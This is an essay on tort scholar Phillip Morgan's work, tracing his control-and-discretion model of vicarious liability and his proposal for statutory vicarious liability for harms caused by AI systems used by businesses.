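# Phillip Morgan on vicarious liability as a model for harms caused by AI

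## Vicarious liability and Morgan's 2012 proposal to recast it

Vicarious liability is a rule of tort law, the body of law under which someone who has suffered a civil wrong, such as negligence, can claim compensation. It makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a wrong committed by another, usually an employee. Phillip Morgan, a barrister and tort scholar who holds the Chair of Private Law at York according to the University of York's *Professor Phillip Morgan* page, wrote about this rule before turning to AI, and the later work builds on the earlier. An AI system cannot commit a tort, so Morgan wants a statute that would make businesses liable for the AI they use, much as they are liable for their employees. Whether that is a good idea depends a good deal on why employers are liable for their employees, a question on which Morgan already had views.

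### One careless driver

Suppose a bakery employs a driver, who reverses the van without looking and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The driver has committed the tort of negligence, so the pedestrian can sue the driver. The pedestrian can also sue the bakery, even if the bakery hired and trained the driver carefully and did nothing wrong itself. The pedestrian can be compensated only once for the injury, but the bakery is more likely than the driver to have insurance.

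For the claim against the bakery to work, there has to be a tort. If the driver took every reasonable care and the pedestrian ran out behind the van, the bakery owes nothing under this rule. The driver also has to stand in the right kind of relationship to the bakery, and employment always qualifies. Finally, the tort needs a close connection with that relationship. Lord Burrows (2023), in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Appellant) v BXB (Respondent)*, the UK Supreme Court's restatement of the subject, described a wrong "so closely connected with acts that the tortfeasor was authorised to do" that one can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. (The tortfeasor is whoever committed the tort.)

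Deliberate wrongs are harder cases than reversing the van. Until 2001 English courts used a formula from Sir John Salmond's 1907 textbook, under which an employer was liable for wrongs it had authorised and for unauthorised ways of doing authorised things. *Discerning the Form at the Second Stage of Vicarious Liability* (Beuermann 2022) traces the formula's history. The sexual abuse of children is hard to describe as an unauthorised way of looking after them. So in 2001, when the warden of a school boarding house had abused the boys in his care, the House of Lords turned to the close connection test and held the employer liable. By contrast, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had payroll data so that he could pass it to outside auditors, and who put it on the internet out of spite against the company.

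The victim may have other claims against the employer, which Morgan (2012), in *Recasting Vicarious Liability*, insists on keeping separate from vicarious liability. One is for breach of a direct duty that the employer itself owes the victim. The bakery breaches this duty only if it is itself at fault, for instance by giving the keys to someone it should have known was a dangerous driver, or by never checking on the driver afterwards. Another is for breach of a non-delegable duty, where a business can delegate the work but remains liable if it goes wrong. Morgan's example is bailment, the holding of another person's goods. A firm that takes in a customer's coat may get someone else to look after it, but if that person carelessly ruins it, the firm has breached its own duty to the customer. If an employer owes no non-delegable duty and has properly selected, trained and monitored its worker,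 the victim can rely only on vicarious liability.

### Why should an employer pay?

Vicarious liability is an odd rule, since tort law mostly makes people pay for their own faults. Judges have tended to defend it in two ways, but Morgan finds neither good enough.

The loss-spreading argument is that an employer can insure and pass the cost on in its prices, so that many people each bear a little of it. Morgan takes up two objections from the tort scholar Robert Stevens. First, a household with no insurance is still vicariously liable for its domestic staff, and it has no customers to pass the cost to. Second, the state can spread losses more widely than any employer, so the argument would justify making the state liable instead. Morgan adds the example of the police, where loss-spreading doesn't explain why liability for a constable's tort stops with the Chief Constable when the whole nation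 could share the cost more thinly.

Enterprise liability is the theory that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its losses. One objection is that charities and government departments make no profit but are still vicariously liable. Douglas Brodie, who has written a book defending the theory, replies that a charity still runs risks for its own benefit and that profit need not mean money. Jenny Steele, a colleague of Morgan's at York, has suggested a moral version, under which it would be unfair for one individual to bear all the risk of work that the community needs. Morgan thinks this is really loss spreading, with the same problem of where to stop. Independent contractors, who are in business on their own account and are hired to produce a result, are another difficulty for the theory. Their work often serves the hiring firm's enterprise just as an employee's does, but the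 firm is not vicariously liable for it.

Morgan quotes Stevens against the idea that several weak reasons for vicarious liability could add up to a strong one: "Justifications for legal rules are not like the ingredients of vegetable soup." The courts have been more receptive. Lord Justice Ward held in 2012 that the doctrine rests on a combination of policies, and Brown (2021), in *Developing a Contextual Pluralist Model of Vicarious Liability*, still found no unifying rationale. By 2023 Burrows had settled on a core idea close to enterprise liability. On this view, whoever benefits from the activities of a person integrated into its organisation should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in the course of those activities.

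Morgan instead starts from attribution, which in Stevens's sense means asking whose team the wrongdoer plays for. In this analogy, a goal counts for the team whether a professional or an amateur scored it. Morgan combines attribution with the older idea of control.

### Volunteers, priests and soldiers

English law had long divided workers into employees, for whose torts the employer is liable, and independent contractors, for whose torts it is not. Many people fit neither category. Soldiers have no contract of employment with the Crown, but courts regularly hold the Ministry of Defence liable for their torts. Catholic priests serve under canon law, and volunteers may have no contract with anyone.

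Judges responded by adding exceptions. One held the master of a hunt liable for trespasses by followers on horseback. Another held school governors liable for a pupil's negligent steering of the school's rowing eight. A nightclub was held liable for a doorman whose contract was with a security firm and whom the club did not pay, because the club's managers controlled him and he worked as part of its business. Morgan reads these decisions as really based on control, whatever label the judges used, and "agent" as the most flexible of those labels.

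Jason Neyers had argued the opposite, that the whole doctrine comes from contract. On this theory, an employer impliedly promises to cover the employee's legal liabilities, and the victim can enforce that promise in the employee's place. Morgan answers that no employer would promise to cover a child abuser, yet employers are liable for abuse. Neyers accepts the difficulty and says those cases are either wrong or really about the employer's own fault. The nightclub is also a problem for his theory, because it had no contract with the doorman.

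The article is mainly concerned with volunteers, and Morgan's example is St John Ambulance, a charity that provides first aid at public events. The charity carefully selects and trains a volunteer and checks that they meet industry standards. On duty, the volunteer tries to treat a heart attack with Reiki, a kind of healing by the laying on of hands, and the patient is harmed. St John Ambulance itself has done nothing wrong, so it has broken no direct duty. If a paramedic employed by the National Health Service made the same mistake after the same selection and training, the NHS would be vicariously liable. If vicarious liability covers only people with employment contracts, then only the NHS patient can recover from the organisation, because of a contract that neither patient could have seen.

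Volunteers also lose out if vicarious liability does not cover them. Claimants usually sue the employer because it has the money, and employers in practice do not ask their employees to pay them back, so vicarious liability protects an employee's savings. Without it, claimants would sue the volunteer instead. Meanwhile, the charity gains a cost advantage over commercial rivals bidding for the same contracts, at the expense of its unpaid volunteers.

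Morgan rejects closing the gap by declaring that the charity owes patients a non-delegable duty. Such duties are easy to invent (the jurist Glanville Williams called them a "logical fraud"). And because a non-delegable duty does not depend on a close connection between the tort and the wrongdoer's role, the charity would be more heavily liable for its volunteers than for its paid staff. Morgan wants the two treated alike, which seems a fair reason to prefer widening vicarious liability itself.

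### The two axes

Morgan proposes replacing the list of exceptions with a chart. The chart includes a relationship only if one party, the principal, has assigned the other a task with a purpose, and the task benefits the principal or serves the principal's objectives.

The horizontal axis shows day-to-day control, which covers hours, place, uniform, discipline, lunch breaks and everything else about the working day except the method of the work. The armed forces are at the high end, since their control continues off duty and disobeying a lawful order can be a crime. A volunteer who cleans a church hall after hours is at the low end, since the church can only shut them out. Actual control is enough. English law may not recognise a monk's vow of obedience, but an abbot typically controls a monk more than most employers control their workers.

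The vertical axis is discretion in role, which is how much freedom the person has in deciding how to do the job. The hall cleaner can use any method and equipment so long as the hall ends up clean, while the first-aider has to follow set procedures.

The position on the chart then decides whether the principal is answerable for that person. The more discretion the person has, the more day-to-day control is needed for liability, and at the extreme of discretion the control has to be extremely high. Morgan never specifies how much control a given level of discretion requires. Positions are only relative, and Morgan concedes that cases near the boundary will be hard to place. Even when a person falls on the liable side of the boundary, the principal is liable only for torts closely connected with that person's role. Morgan allows that courts might apply this requirement more or less strictly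 in different regions of the chart.

The chart fits the decided cases well, partly because Morgan drew it with those cases in view. It is more useful for workers no court has yet considered. Morgan expects it to cover some franchisees, who must run their shops by the brand's instructions, and some science PhD students who keep fixed hours in a laboratory and work on their supervisor's project with little say in how they do it.

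English law does not hold parents liable for their children's torts merely because they are parents, which makes children a good test of theories of vicarious liability. A rival proposal at the time, taken from the Supreme Court of Canada, made liability depend on how close the relationship is between the wrongdoer and the defendant, yet few relationships are closer than parent and child. On Morgan's account, a child at play has no assigned task to plot on the chart. Homework cannot be plotted either, because although the parent assigns it, it serves the parent's objectives for the child rather than the parent's own. Washing the parent's car can be plotted, but the child normally decides how to do it, so the parent is normally not liable, just as they would not be for a scout who washes cars for a small fee. The parent would be liable only if they dictated every step and punished departures,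 as would anyone else who ran a car wash that way. Work in the family business may or may not qualify, depending on the same two measures.

The standard objection to any control test is the surgeon. A hospital hires surgeons because they can do what its managers cannot, so how can it be said to control them? Morgan replies that nothing prevents a hospital from laying down the procedures its surgeons must follow, just as a shipping company can tell its captains whether to navigate by GPS or by eye when land is in sight. It cannot tell a harbour pilot how to pilot the ship. What separates the captain from the pilot is the employer's right to give orders, whether or not the employer has the skill or ever uses the right. (A senior surgeon does not become vicariously liable for a junior one, because the senior's authority is only borrowed from the hospital.)

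This preserves the idea of control but makes the chart harder to use. Morgan defines discretion partly by the direction a person receives, and a surgeon receives very little while operating. If the discretion axis measures direction in practice, surgeons have so much discretion that only very tight control of the rest of their day could make the hospital liable. If it measures what the hospital could order, hardly any employee has much discretion, and the axis barely distinguishes one employee from another. Morgan does not say which of the two it measures.

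### What the courts did

The Court of Appeal decided *JGE v Trustees of Portsmouth Roman Catholic Diocesan Trust* in July 2012, four months before Morgan's article came out. The claimant alleged that a parish priest had sexually abused her when she was a child in a home run by nuns. The preliminary question was whether the bishop could be vicariously liable for the priest, given that the two had no contract. The trial judge had held that he could, applying a test of how close their relationship was.

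By a majority, the Court of Appeal agreed with the result but dropped that test. Lord Justice Ward objected that parent and child "could not be closer". Morgan counts this as the court accepting a criticism from one of Morgan's earlier articles. There is good reason to think so, since Ward had cited the article a few paragraphs before, though for a different point, and the passage on parents does not mention Morgan. Lord Justice Davis also referred to two of Morgan's articles, calling them "interesting and forthright". The judges did not assess the two axes, which they had not seen in print.

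Ward replaced the closeness test with the question of whether the relationship was "akin to employment", meaning so near to it in character that liability would be just and fair. Davis, whose view was closer to Morgan's, looked at whether the defendant could exercise some control over the person's activities and whether those activities furthered the defendant's purposes. Ward disagreed about control, writing that there could be "no question" of an employer telling a brain surgeon how to do the work. Morgan, who had time to discuss the decision before publication, called the new test an incremental step that would cover many people without contracts. But he complained that Ward put too much weight on pay and that cases such as hunt followers would still need a separate explanation.

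The Supreme Court adopted "akin to employment" later in 2012 and for some years applied it generously. In 2016 it held the prison service liable for a prisoner who negligently dropped a sack of rice on a member of the kitchen staff, and Lord Reed said that control was of limited importance in justifying liability. In *Barclays*, decided in 2020, the bank had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and many alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank booked the appointments and supplied the form, but the doctor worked from home, took a fee for each report, could refuse appointments and had plenty of other patients. Lady Hale said the question was whether the wrongdoer was in business on his own account or in a relationship akin to employment, and the doctor was plainly the former. The barrister Michael Patrick, in Hailsham Chambers' *Vicarious Liability*, concluded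 that the long expansion of the doctrine was over. The bank would probably have escaped liability under Morgan's chart too, because it had little control over the doctor's day. But Morgan had treated "employee" and "contractor" as labels for a conclusion, and *Barclays* made the distinction between them decisive again.

*BXB*, in 2023, is the fullest statement of the present test. The claimant was a member of a Jehovah's Witness congregation whom one of its elders had raped. To decide whether a relationship is akin to employment, Burrows listed features that a court may weigh:

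- payment, in money or in kind
- how integral the work is to the organisation
- the defendant's control over the work
- whether the work benefits the organisation or furthers its aims
- the arrangements for appointment and termination
- whether the role fits into a hierarchy

Although the elder was unpaid, the relationship requirement was met because the organisation had assigned him the work, the work served its aims, and it could appoint and remove him. The claim failed on the close connection test, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the organisation was not liable for the rape, according to the court's summary of the case. An extract on vLex's page for *BXB* shows that at least one later judgment, *MXX v A Secondary School*, restates the law from *Barclays* and *BXB*.

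No court appears to have adopted the two axes. An older University of York profile, *Dr Phillip Morgan*, lists approving citations of Morgan's work by the High Court of Australia and the Supreme Court of Ireland, but does not identify the writings cited. In England, control remains one of six listed factors, and discretion in role is not a separate factor. Even so, the St John Ambulance patient is probably better off, because lack of pay no longer rules out vicarious liability, and a volunteer whom the charity trains, puts on duty and can dismiss looks much more like the elder than like the bank's doctor.

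## The liability gap when a machine replaces an employee

The patient in Morgan's St John Ambulance example risks losing a claim because the first-aider has no contract of employment. When an AI system does the work, the problem is more basic, because in law there is no wrongdoer. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem as part of a study of autonomous systems, meaning systems that make decisions independently of human control. Morgan co-wrote the paper with engineers, a hospital doctor and a philosopher.

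Engineers cannot list in advance everything a self-driving car might meet on a city street, so they train the system on examples instead of writing out all the rules. The results can be erratic. In one illustration, the software assigns an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". This gap matters to tort law because a system can injure someone even though everyone who built and ran it took reasonable care.

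### No tort, no vicarious liability

The legal argument starts with an ordinary case in which employee A negligently injures B, and A's employer, C, is vicariously liable. C then replaces A with an autonomous system, Φ, which injures B in the same way. B cannot sue Φ, because Φ is not a legal person and has no legal duties. C is not vicariously liable either, because there is no tort, even though the same conduct by A would have been a tort.

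Suppose the bakery replaces its van with a robot that delivers bread along the pavement. The robot reverses without detecting a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg. If a careless human driver had caused the injury, the pedestrian could have sued both the driver and the bakery, but neither claim is available here. The bakery has reduced its legal risk and left the pedestrian worse off, and this would be true even if the robot were more dangerous than the driver. Burton and colleagues think tort law should be neutral between equally risky technologies, and they object that this gap gives firms a reason to replace staff with less safe machines.

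This lost claim is the liability gap. The gap covers only injuries for which the victim would have had a claim if a human had been doing the work. If a careful driver would also have hit the pedestrian, for example, there is no gap, because the pedestrian would have had no claim in that case either.

Burton and colleagues apply the argument to two kinds of system, one of which is the driverless car. Parliament had already passed an Act in 2018 that makes the insurer pay for harm caused by these cars. They call this solution ad hoc because it leaves out other autonomous systems, including other means of delivery.

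The other is AI Clinician, which advises on the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. Doctors can raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about the right balance. AI Clinician takes 48 variables from the patient's electronic record, assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends a dose range for each treatment. It does not use the patient's history and has no access to a physical examination. A system like this might recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor at the bedside could tell was already "waterlogged".

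A doctor decides whether to follow the system's advice, so the patient can still have a claim in some cases. If the doctor should have noticed that the patient was overloaded with fluid, the doctor is negligent and the hospital is vicariously liable. But if it was reasonable to rely on the system, the doctor is not negligent and the hospital is not vicariously liable, even if a human doctor who gave the same advice would have been negligent. The gap is smaller than it would be for a system that treated patients by itself.

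### Should the machine be a legal person?

In *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, a 2025 chapter on driverless cars, Morgan explains that only persons can commit torts, whether human beings or legal persons such as companies. An autonomous vehicle is personal property. The law may hold people responsible for their property, but the property itself has no duties to breach. Porter, Ryan and colleagues, including Morgan, write in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons.

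A legislature could change the current law to let victims sue the machine in its own name, but Morgan does not support that. Burton and colleagues do not advocate full legal personhood for autonomous systems, because it would bring "a host of other problems". A system that was a full legal person could own property, bring lawsuits and hold rights. Burton and colleagues would treat the system as if it were a person only to make its user liable. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, likewise write that holding an AI system itself liable is some way off being possible, "or even appropriate".

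These joint papers discuss personhood in a sentence or two. They show that Morgan rejects full personhood as a remedy for the liability gap, mainly because of its side effects, but they do not argue that no AI system should ever be a legal person. Porter and colleagues do object in principle to treating AI systems as morally responsible, because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". On the separate question of legal personhood, they mostly report that scholars usually oppose it.

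Kelvin Low, Wan Wai Yee and Wu Ying-Chieh make a longer argument in a handbook that Morgan edited with Ernest Lim. Lim and Morgan summarise their chapter in the book's introduction, *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*. Low, Wan and Wu think the comparison with companies is superficial. One reason for having companies is to keep the business's assets separate from those of its owners. They see no similar demand for AI, and they warn that separating the assets could encourage people to take risks at others' expense. An AI person would also need governance rules equivalent to those for companies. In his 2025 chapter, Morgan cites their work as general reading on AI and personhood, but he doesn't say how much of it he accepts.

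The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, treats personhood as more of an open question in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems "may not be sufficiently advanced to warrant this reform option", but that discussion may be needed now in case sufficiently advanced systems arrive soon. The Commission uses "liability gap" more narrowly than Morgan does, to mean a case where "no natural or legal person is liable". Morgan also includes cases where victims have lost an easy claim and have only a difficult one left.

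### What a subsidiary company has that a robot lacks

Morgan had already argued that the wrongdoer in a vicarious liability case need not be human. In *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies*, Morgan (2015) considers businesses that put dangerous work into a subsidiary with hardly any assets. Someone the subsidiary injures can win in court and still collect nothing, while the parent company keeps the money. English courts rarely disregard the legal separation between the two companies, even when the business created it to protect the parent from future claims.

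Morgan proposes treating the subsidiary as the employee. In employment law an employee has to be a human being, but for vicarious liability a relationship "akin to employment" was already enough. So Morgan asks whether the parent controls the subsidiary and has integrated it into its organisation, as an employer does with a worker. If the subsidiary's staff wear the parent's uniform, work among the parent's own staff and take orders from its managers, the parent would probably be liable for the subsidiary's torts. Owning the shares would not be enough, and Morgan would also ignore control that the parent exercises by appointing directors.

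When Morgan wrote, English law had not settled whether a parent company could be vicariously liable for its subsidiary's torts. The Supreme Court of Canada had once proceeded as if such liability were possible, but the tort scholar Christian Witting thought it unlikely to develop. Morgan replied that holding the parent liable takes the legal fiction that a company is a person "to its logical conclusion".

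The article does not mention AI, so what follows for machines is an inference. A company has no body or mind of its own, yet on Morgan's theory it can take the employee's role. If that is right, a robot falls outside vicarious liability because it lacks legal personality, not because it lacks a mind. The law gives legal personality to companies and could in principle give it to robots. Even then, a robot that owned nothing would be no more worth suing than a subsidiary with no assets, and the victim would still need a way to hold whoever deployed it liable.

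The comparison is limited because a company acts through people. If a parent were liable for its subsidiary, the subsidiary would usually be vicariously liable for one of its own employees, so there is normally a careless human. Morgan notes exceptions, where only the company has taken on a duty to the victim. With an autonomous system there may be no careless human, and a court would have to decide what it means for the machine's own conduct to fall below the required standard.

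### Suing someone else

The pedestrian may still have other claims. The bakery itself probably owes a direct duty to take reasonable care in choosing, maintaining, updating and monitoring the robot. The pedestrian must prove that the bakery was at fault, as with its direct duty over staff. Burton and colleagues think a user who follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault, given how complex and opaque these systems are. A non-delegable duty would be stronger, but such duties arise only in particular relationships and are unlikely to help a passer-by.

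The pedestrian could instead sue whoever made the robot, for negligence. The first difficulty is finding the right defendant. In Morgan's driverless car example, different firms may be responsible for the vehicle, its control software, the training data and later updates, and the car may also depend on information from the road network or from other cars. Morgan pointed out in the 2015 article that a victim who knows that one of a firm's employees was careless can sue the firm without knowing which one. The victim loses that advantage when the possible culprits work for different companies.

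Once victims have found a defendant, they must show that the defendant fell below the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner, such as a designer of driving software. This is hard when the system has kept learning since it left the factory. Meeting official safety standards helps the maker's defence. A maker may even be entitled to take a known risk if people want the product, it is as safe as the maker can get it at reasonable cost, and its dangers are not out of proportion to its benefits.

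The victim then has to trace the injury back to the failure, which may take simulations and a search through the system's logs. The maker can reply that something else intervened, such as a hacker or unusual conditions from which the system learned a bad response. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). But the doctrine applies only if the defendant had sole control of the thing that caused the harm, and often no defendant will have had sole control of a system that several firms supply and update.

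Finally, the damage must be of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the failure. Morgan thinks this may defeat some claims, because complex systems can behave in ways that nobody expected. This seems the weakest of the objections, at least for vehicles, because a designer of driving software can foresee that bad driving will injure pedestrians, even if not how the software will fail. Lim and Morgan report that Sandy Steel, another contributor to their handbook, also thinks foreseeability is less of a problem than some writers suggest. Steel adds that AI may sometimes leave better records of what happened. Morgan accepts that a car's logs and footage can make fault easier to determine, particularly where someone outside the car caused the accident.

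The Consumer Protection Act 1987 looks more promising, because it makes producers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which includes a car but may not include software the maker sends to it over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Hot coffee is not defective just because it can scald, since people expect it to be hot. Burton and colleagues think courts will make a similar allowance for the known dangers of autonomous systems.

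The defect must also have existed when the producer supplied the product. A robot that leaves the factory without a defect and later learns to reverse into people may therefore fall outside the Act, unless the victim can show that the way it learns was defective from the start. The Act also has a state-of-the-art defence, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. Courts read this defence narrowly, but Morgan expects it to matter for machine learning, where many faults may come to light only after an accident.

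### The cost of proving it

Even a good claim against a maker may not be worth bringing. Most motor accident claims are for small sums, and insurers settle most of them by rough rules about who is usually to blame. The County Court hears most of the few that go to trial, typically without expert witnesses, because judges treat a driver's fault as a matter of common sense. Judges also require a high standard of driving. A learner has to drive as well as an experienced and careful motorist, and many drivers fall short of that standard even when doing their best.

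A claim against the maker of a driverless car would instead involve an argument about software design, with experts on both sides. A victim with £3,000 of damage would not commission a simulation of the car's decisions. Morgan observes that people injured in ordinary crashes can already sue the car's designer, but do not, because suing the driver is so much simpler. This is good evidence that victims lose the better claim when a machine replaces the driver. It is weaker evidence about how often claims against the maker would fail if victims had no alternative. On that point, Morgan relies on legal reasoning, not a record of failed claims.

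### When a person is supervising

Many automated systems still have a human supervisor who can commit a tort. Engineers commonly grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2 a human drives with assistance, and at Level 3 the car drives itself but may ask a human to take over. If the bakery employs a safety driver who negligently falls asleep, it is vicariously liable in the usual way. The same applies in an office. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce believes an employer can be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI even if the employer is blameless.

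This does not fully replace the claim against a human driver. Morgan cites research suggesting that a person who is only observing may be unable to match an active driver's awareness of the road or speed of reaction. If the car signals for help too late, a court can find that the safety driver was not negligent, in which case the victim loses, or it can blame the safety driver for failing to do what no human could have done. Morgan considers the second outcome much more objectionable than the rule for learner drivers, who have to meet a standard that other people can reach.

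Lawton and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. They think the driver would probably still be liable in the UK.

Their main concern is doctors. Suppose that a system recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin, and that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, which the doctor has no way of knowing. Guidance from NHS England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the doctor is the easiest person to sue, since the claim needs less evidence than one against the developer, and the hospital's vicarious liability ensures that someone can pay. Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat, and use the term "liability sink". (Tom Lawton, who heads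 clinical AI at a hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

In *Mind the Gaps*, a doctor who reasonably relies on AI Clinician is not negligent, and the patient goes without compensation. That outcome depends on the court accepting the reliance as reasonable. If the court is strict about this, the doctor and the hospital bear the loss instead. Lawton and colleagues predict that courts will be strict, but they discuss no decided case in which a doctor was held liable for following an AI recommendation, so their prediction is untested. The developer is likely to avoid paying either way. A doctor found liable can seek a contribution from the developer, but only by showing that the developer was also liable to the patient, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

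The hospital will normally pay the damages, but the claim still rests on a finding that the doctor was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally, whoever pays. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failure, such as poor training in the use of the system, but Lawton and colleagues think the claim against the doctor is easier to establish.

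They warn that many clinicians may respond by turning the machine off. There is some evidence that clinicians are worried. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI agents that prescribe drugs, the overriding concern in the written comments was that clinicians would unfairly be held liable for the system's mistakes. Some physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) questioned whether they should even look at an AI tool's output, because they were unsure of the legal consequences.

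Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that give doctors something other than a recommendation to accept or reject. The diabetes system, for example, could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, leaving the doctor and patient to decide together. Lawton and colleagues think doctors would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood and had really made. If the predictions were wrong, the patient would still need a claim against the developer, and they suggest reforming product liability to provide one.

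## The 2024 proposal for statutory vicarious liability

Morgan's main remedy would help victims to sue whoever uses an AI system, whereas the product liability reform that Lawton and colleagues suggest would help them to sue whoever built it. Morgan sets out his remedy in *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in the handbook he edited with Lim. The chapter's abstract, the handbook's introduction and Morgan's 2025 chapter on driverless cars outline the remedy and the principle behind it, but don't give the terms of the proposed statute or the full argument against the alternatives.

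### From tech neutrality to tech-impartiality

The principle first appeared in 2019 as "tech neutrality". Burton and colleagues started from the idea that tort law affects behaviour, which they think it does most strongly in organisations. They reasoned that a firm that has to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to work more safely, so the law should encourage a new technology only if it is safer than the old way of working, and discourage it only if it is less safe.

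By 2024 Morgan called the principle tech-impartiality and divided it into two parts. The first, deterrence, is the 2019 principle almost unchanged. The second is that victims should not lose rights because a new technology has replaced an existing system of work. Morgan had objected in the 2019 paper that users of AI reduce their liability at the victim's expense, but the principle in that paper concerned only incentives.

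The second part, which concerns victims, matters most when the robot is safer than the person it replaces. If deterrence were the only aim, the law could encourage the switch, perhaps by excusing the bakery from some of its liability. The second part rules that out, because the few people the robot does injure should keep their claims. Deterrence also limits how much liability the law should impose, since extra liability would discourage firms from using a robot that is no more dangerous than a person. Burton and colleagues warn against creating "new avenues of claim" that people harmed by other technologies, or by humans, do not have.

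Neither part determines how generous the law should be overall. In the 2025 chapter, Morgan suggests it may be time for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for both human drivers and driverless vehicles. That would be as impartial as applying a negligence standard to both.

### The proposed claim

Burton and colleagues would treat an AI system as a person only for the purpose of making its user liable. They point out that autonomous systems can already make contracts on behalf of their users, and they think it "not outlandish" to treat these systems as a kind of agent in tort too. If the statute copies the rule for employees, a pedestrian hit by the bakery's robot would have to show that the robot did something that would have been negligent in a human employee, and that this was closely connected with its work for the bakery. The pedestrian would not have to show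 that the bakery or the maker was at fault.

English courts are unlikely to extend vicarious liability to AI unless Parliament legislates. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce shares Morgan's view that existing vicarious liability does not cover an AI's own actions, as Mandagere reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026).

Burton and colleagues would make the user liable rather than the maker because, if only the maker's liability increased, the bakery would still escape liability by replacing its driver with a robot. The maker might pass the damages on to bakeries by raising the robot's price, but a careful bakery and a careless one would probably pay the same price, whereas direct liability would cost the careless one more.

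Morgan would limit the claim to commercial settings, probably because the liability gap arises when a business replaces its employees, and a family that buys a robot lawnmower usually hasn't replaced an employee. Some victims would still go uncompensated. For example, a person who carelessly mows over a neighbour's foot is liable in negligence, but the owner of a robot mower that injures someone in the same way may not be.

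The meaning of "commercial" also matters. St John Ambulance and NHS hospitals are not businesses in the ordinary sense, but on Morgan's 2012 argument both are liable for the people who work for them. If the Act excluded them, a patient harmed by a charity's AI first-aid system would have no equivalent claim. To be consistent, Morgan would need "commercial" to cover any organisation that uses AI in its work.

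Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) had reached a similar rule by different reasoning. Huberman starts from corrective justice, the view that tort law makes a particular wrongdoer repair a particular victim's loss. Huberman argues that deployers use machines for their own purposes and so help to produce the harm, much as employers do. Huberman calls the machine a "pure legal agent", meaning that its acts can make the deployer liable although the machine has no rights or duties.

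This is closer to Morgan's 2012 article than Morgan's own argument about AI is. In 2012 Morgan justified vicarious liability partly by attribution, which depends on whose team the wrongdoer plays for. The argument for the AI statute is mostly about incentives and lost claims, which explain why somebody should pay but explain less well why this defendant owes this victim. Morgan could use the older argument here too, since a robot that only delivers a bakery's bread is clearly on the bakery's team.

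### An invented example

Suppose a delivery firm can use either a human driver or an AI driver, and that each would cause 15 accidents a year, costing the victim £20,000 per accident. In 10 of the 15, the driving is negligent by human standards. When the AI is driving, victims can prove that some person or company was at fault in only 3 cases.

| Driver and rule | Accidents compensated | Total damages |
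|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary vicarious liability | 10 | £200,000 |
| AI, claims based on someone's proven fault | 3 | £60,000 |
| AI, strict liability | 15 | £300,000 |
| AI, statutory vicarious liability at the human standard | 10 | £200,000 |

Without reform, switching to the AI driver prevents no accidents but cuts total damages by £140,000, because seven victims lose their compensation. The firm may save more than £140,000, since the maker might pay some of the remaining £60,000. Even a much worse machine could save the firm money. If an AI driver caused 30 accidents and victims could prove fault in one case out of five, damages would be £120,000, compared with £200,000 for the human driver.

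Strict liability has the opposite problem. An AI driver that caused only 12 accidents would cost the firm £240,000, £40,000 more than the human driver who causes 15. Under statutory vicarious liability, if two-thirds of the 12 accidents were negligent, the firm would pay £160,000 and have a reason to choose the safer machine.

These results assume the AI and the human make the same mix of mistakes. Morgan notes that driverless vehicles may crash in situations where a human would not. Suppose all 15 of the AI's accidents are like this, because it sometimes mistakes a pedestrian in plain view for a road sign. Each would be negligent if a human were driving, so the firm would pay £300,000 in damages even though the machine injures no more people than the human driver did.

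Whether that is impartial may depend on what Morgan's 2025 version of the principle means by "the risk of legally recognised harms", which could cover all injuries or only wrongful ones. If only wrongful ones count, the machine is riskier and the firm should pay more. Morgan could take that view, but would then have to accept that firms may pay different amounts for machines that hurt the same number of people.

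### The alternatives

Lim and Morgan list the other models the chapter considers. Some borrow from the law on children, slaves and animals, and the others are no-fault funds and proposed European reforms. The reasons for rejecting these other models can mostly be inferred from tech-impartiality.

The rule for children would give victims little more than the direct duty claim they already have, since parents are normally liable only for their own careless supervision. In Roman law, a master whose slave committed a wrong could pay damages or hand the slave over to the victim. On that model, the bakery could give the injured pedestrian the robot instead of paying damages, even if the robot was worth less.

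English law has two main rules for animals. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the damage it does, while the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that caused the damage. The tiger rule would make deployers liable for accidents that nobody could have avoided. Huberman also thinks the comparison with wild animals is wrong for machines that are safer than the people they replace. The dog rule would not help victims when they most need it, which is when a system goes wrong in a way nobody had seen before.

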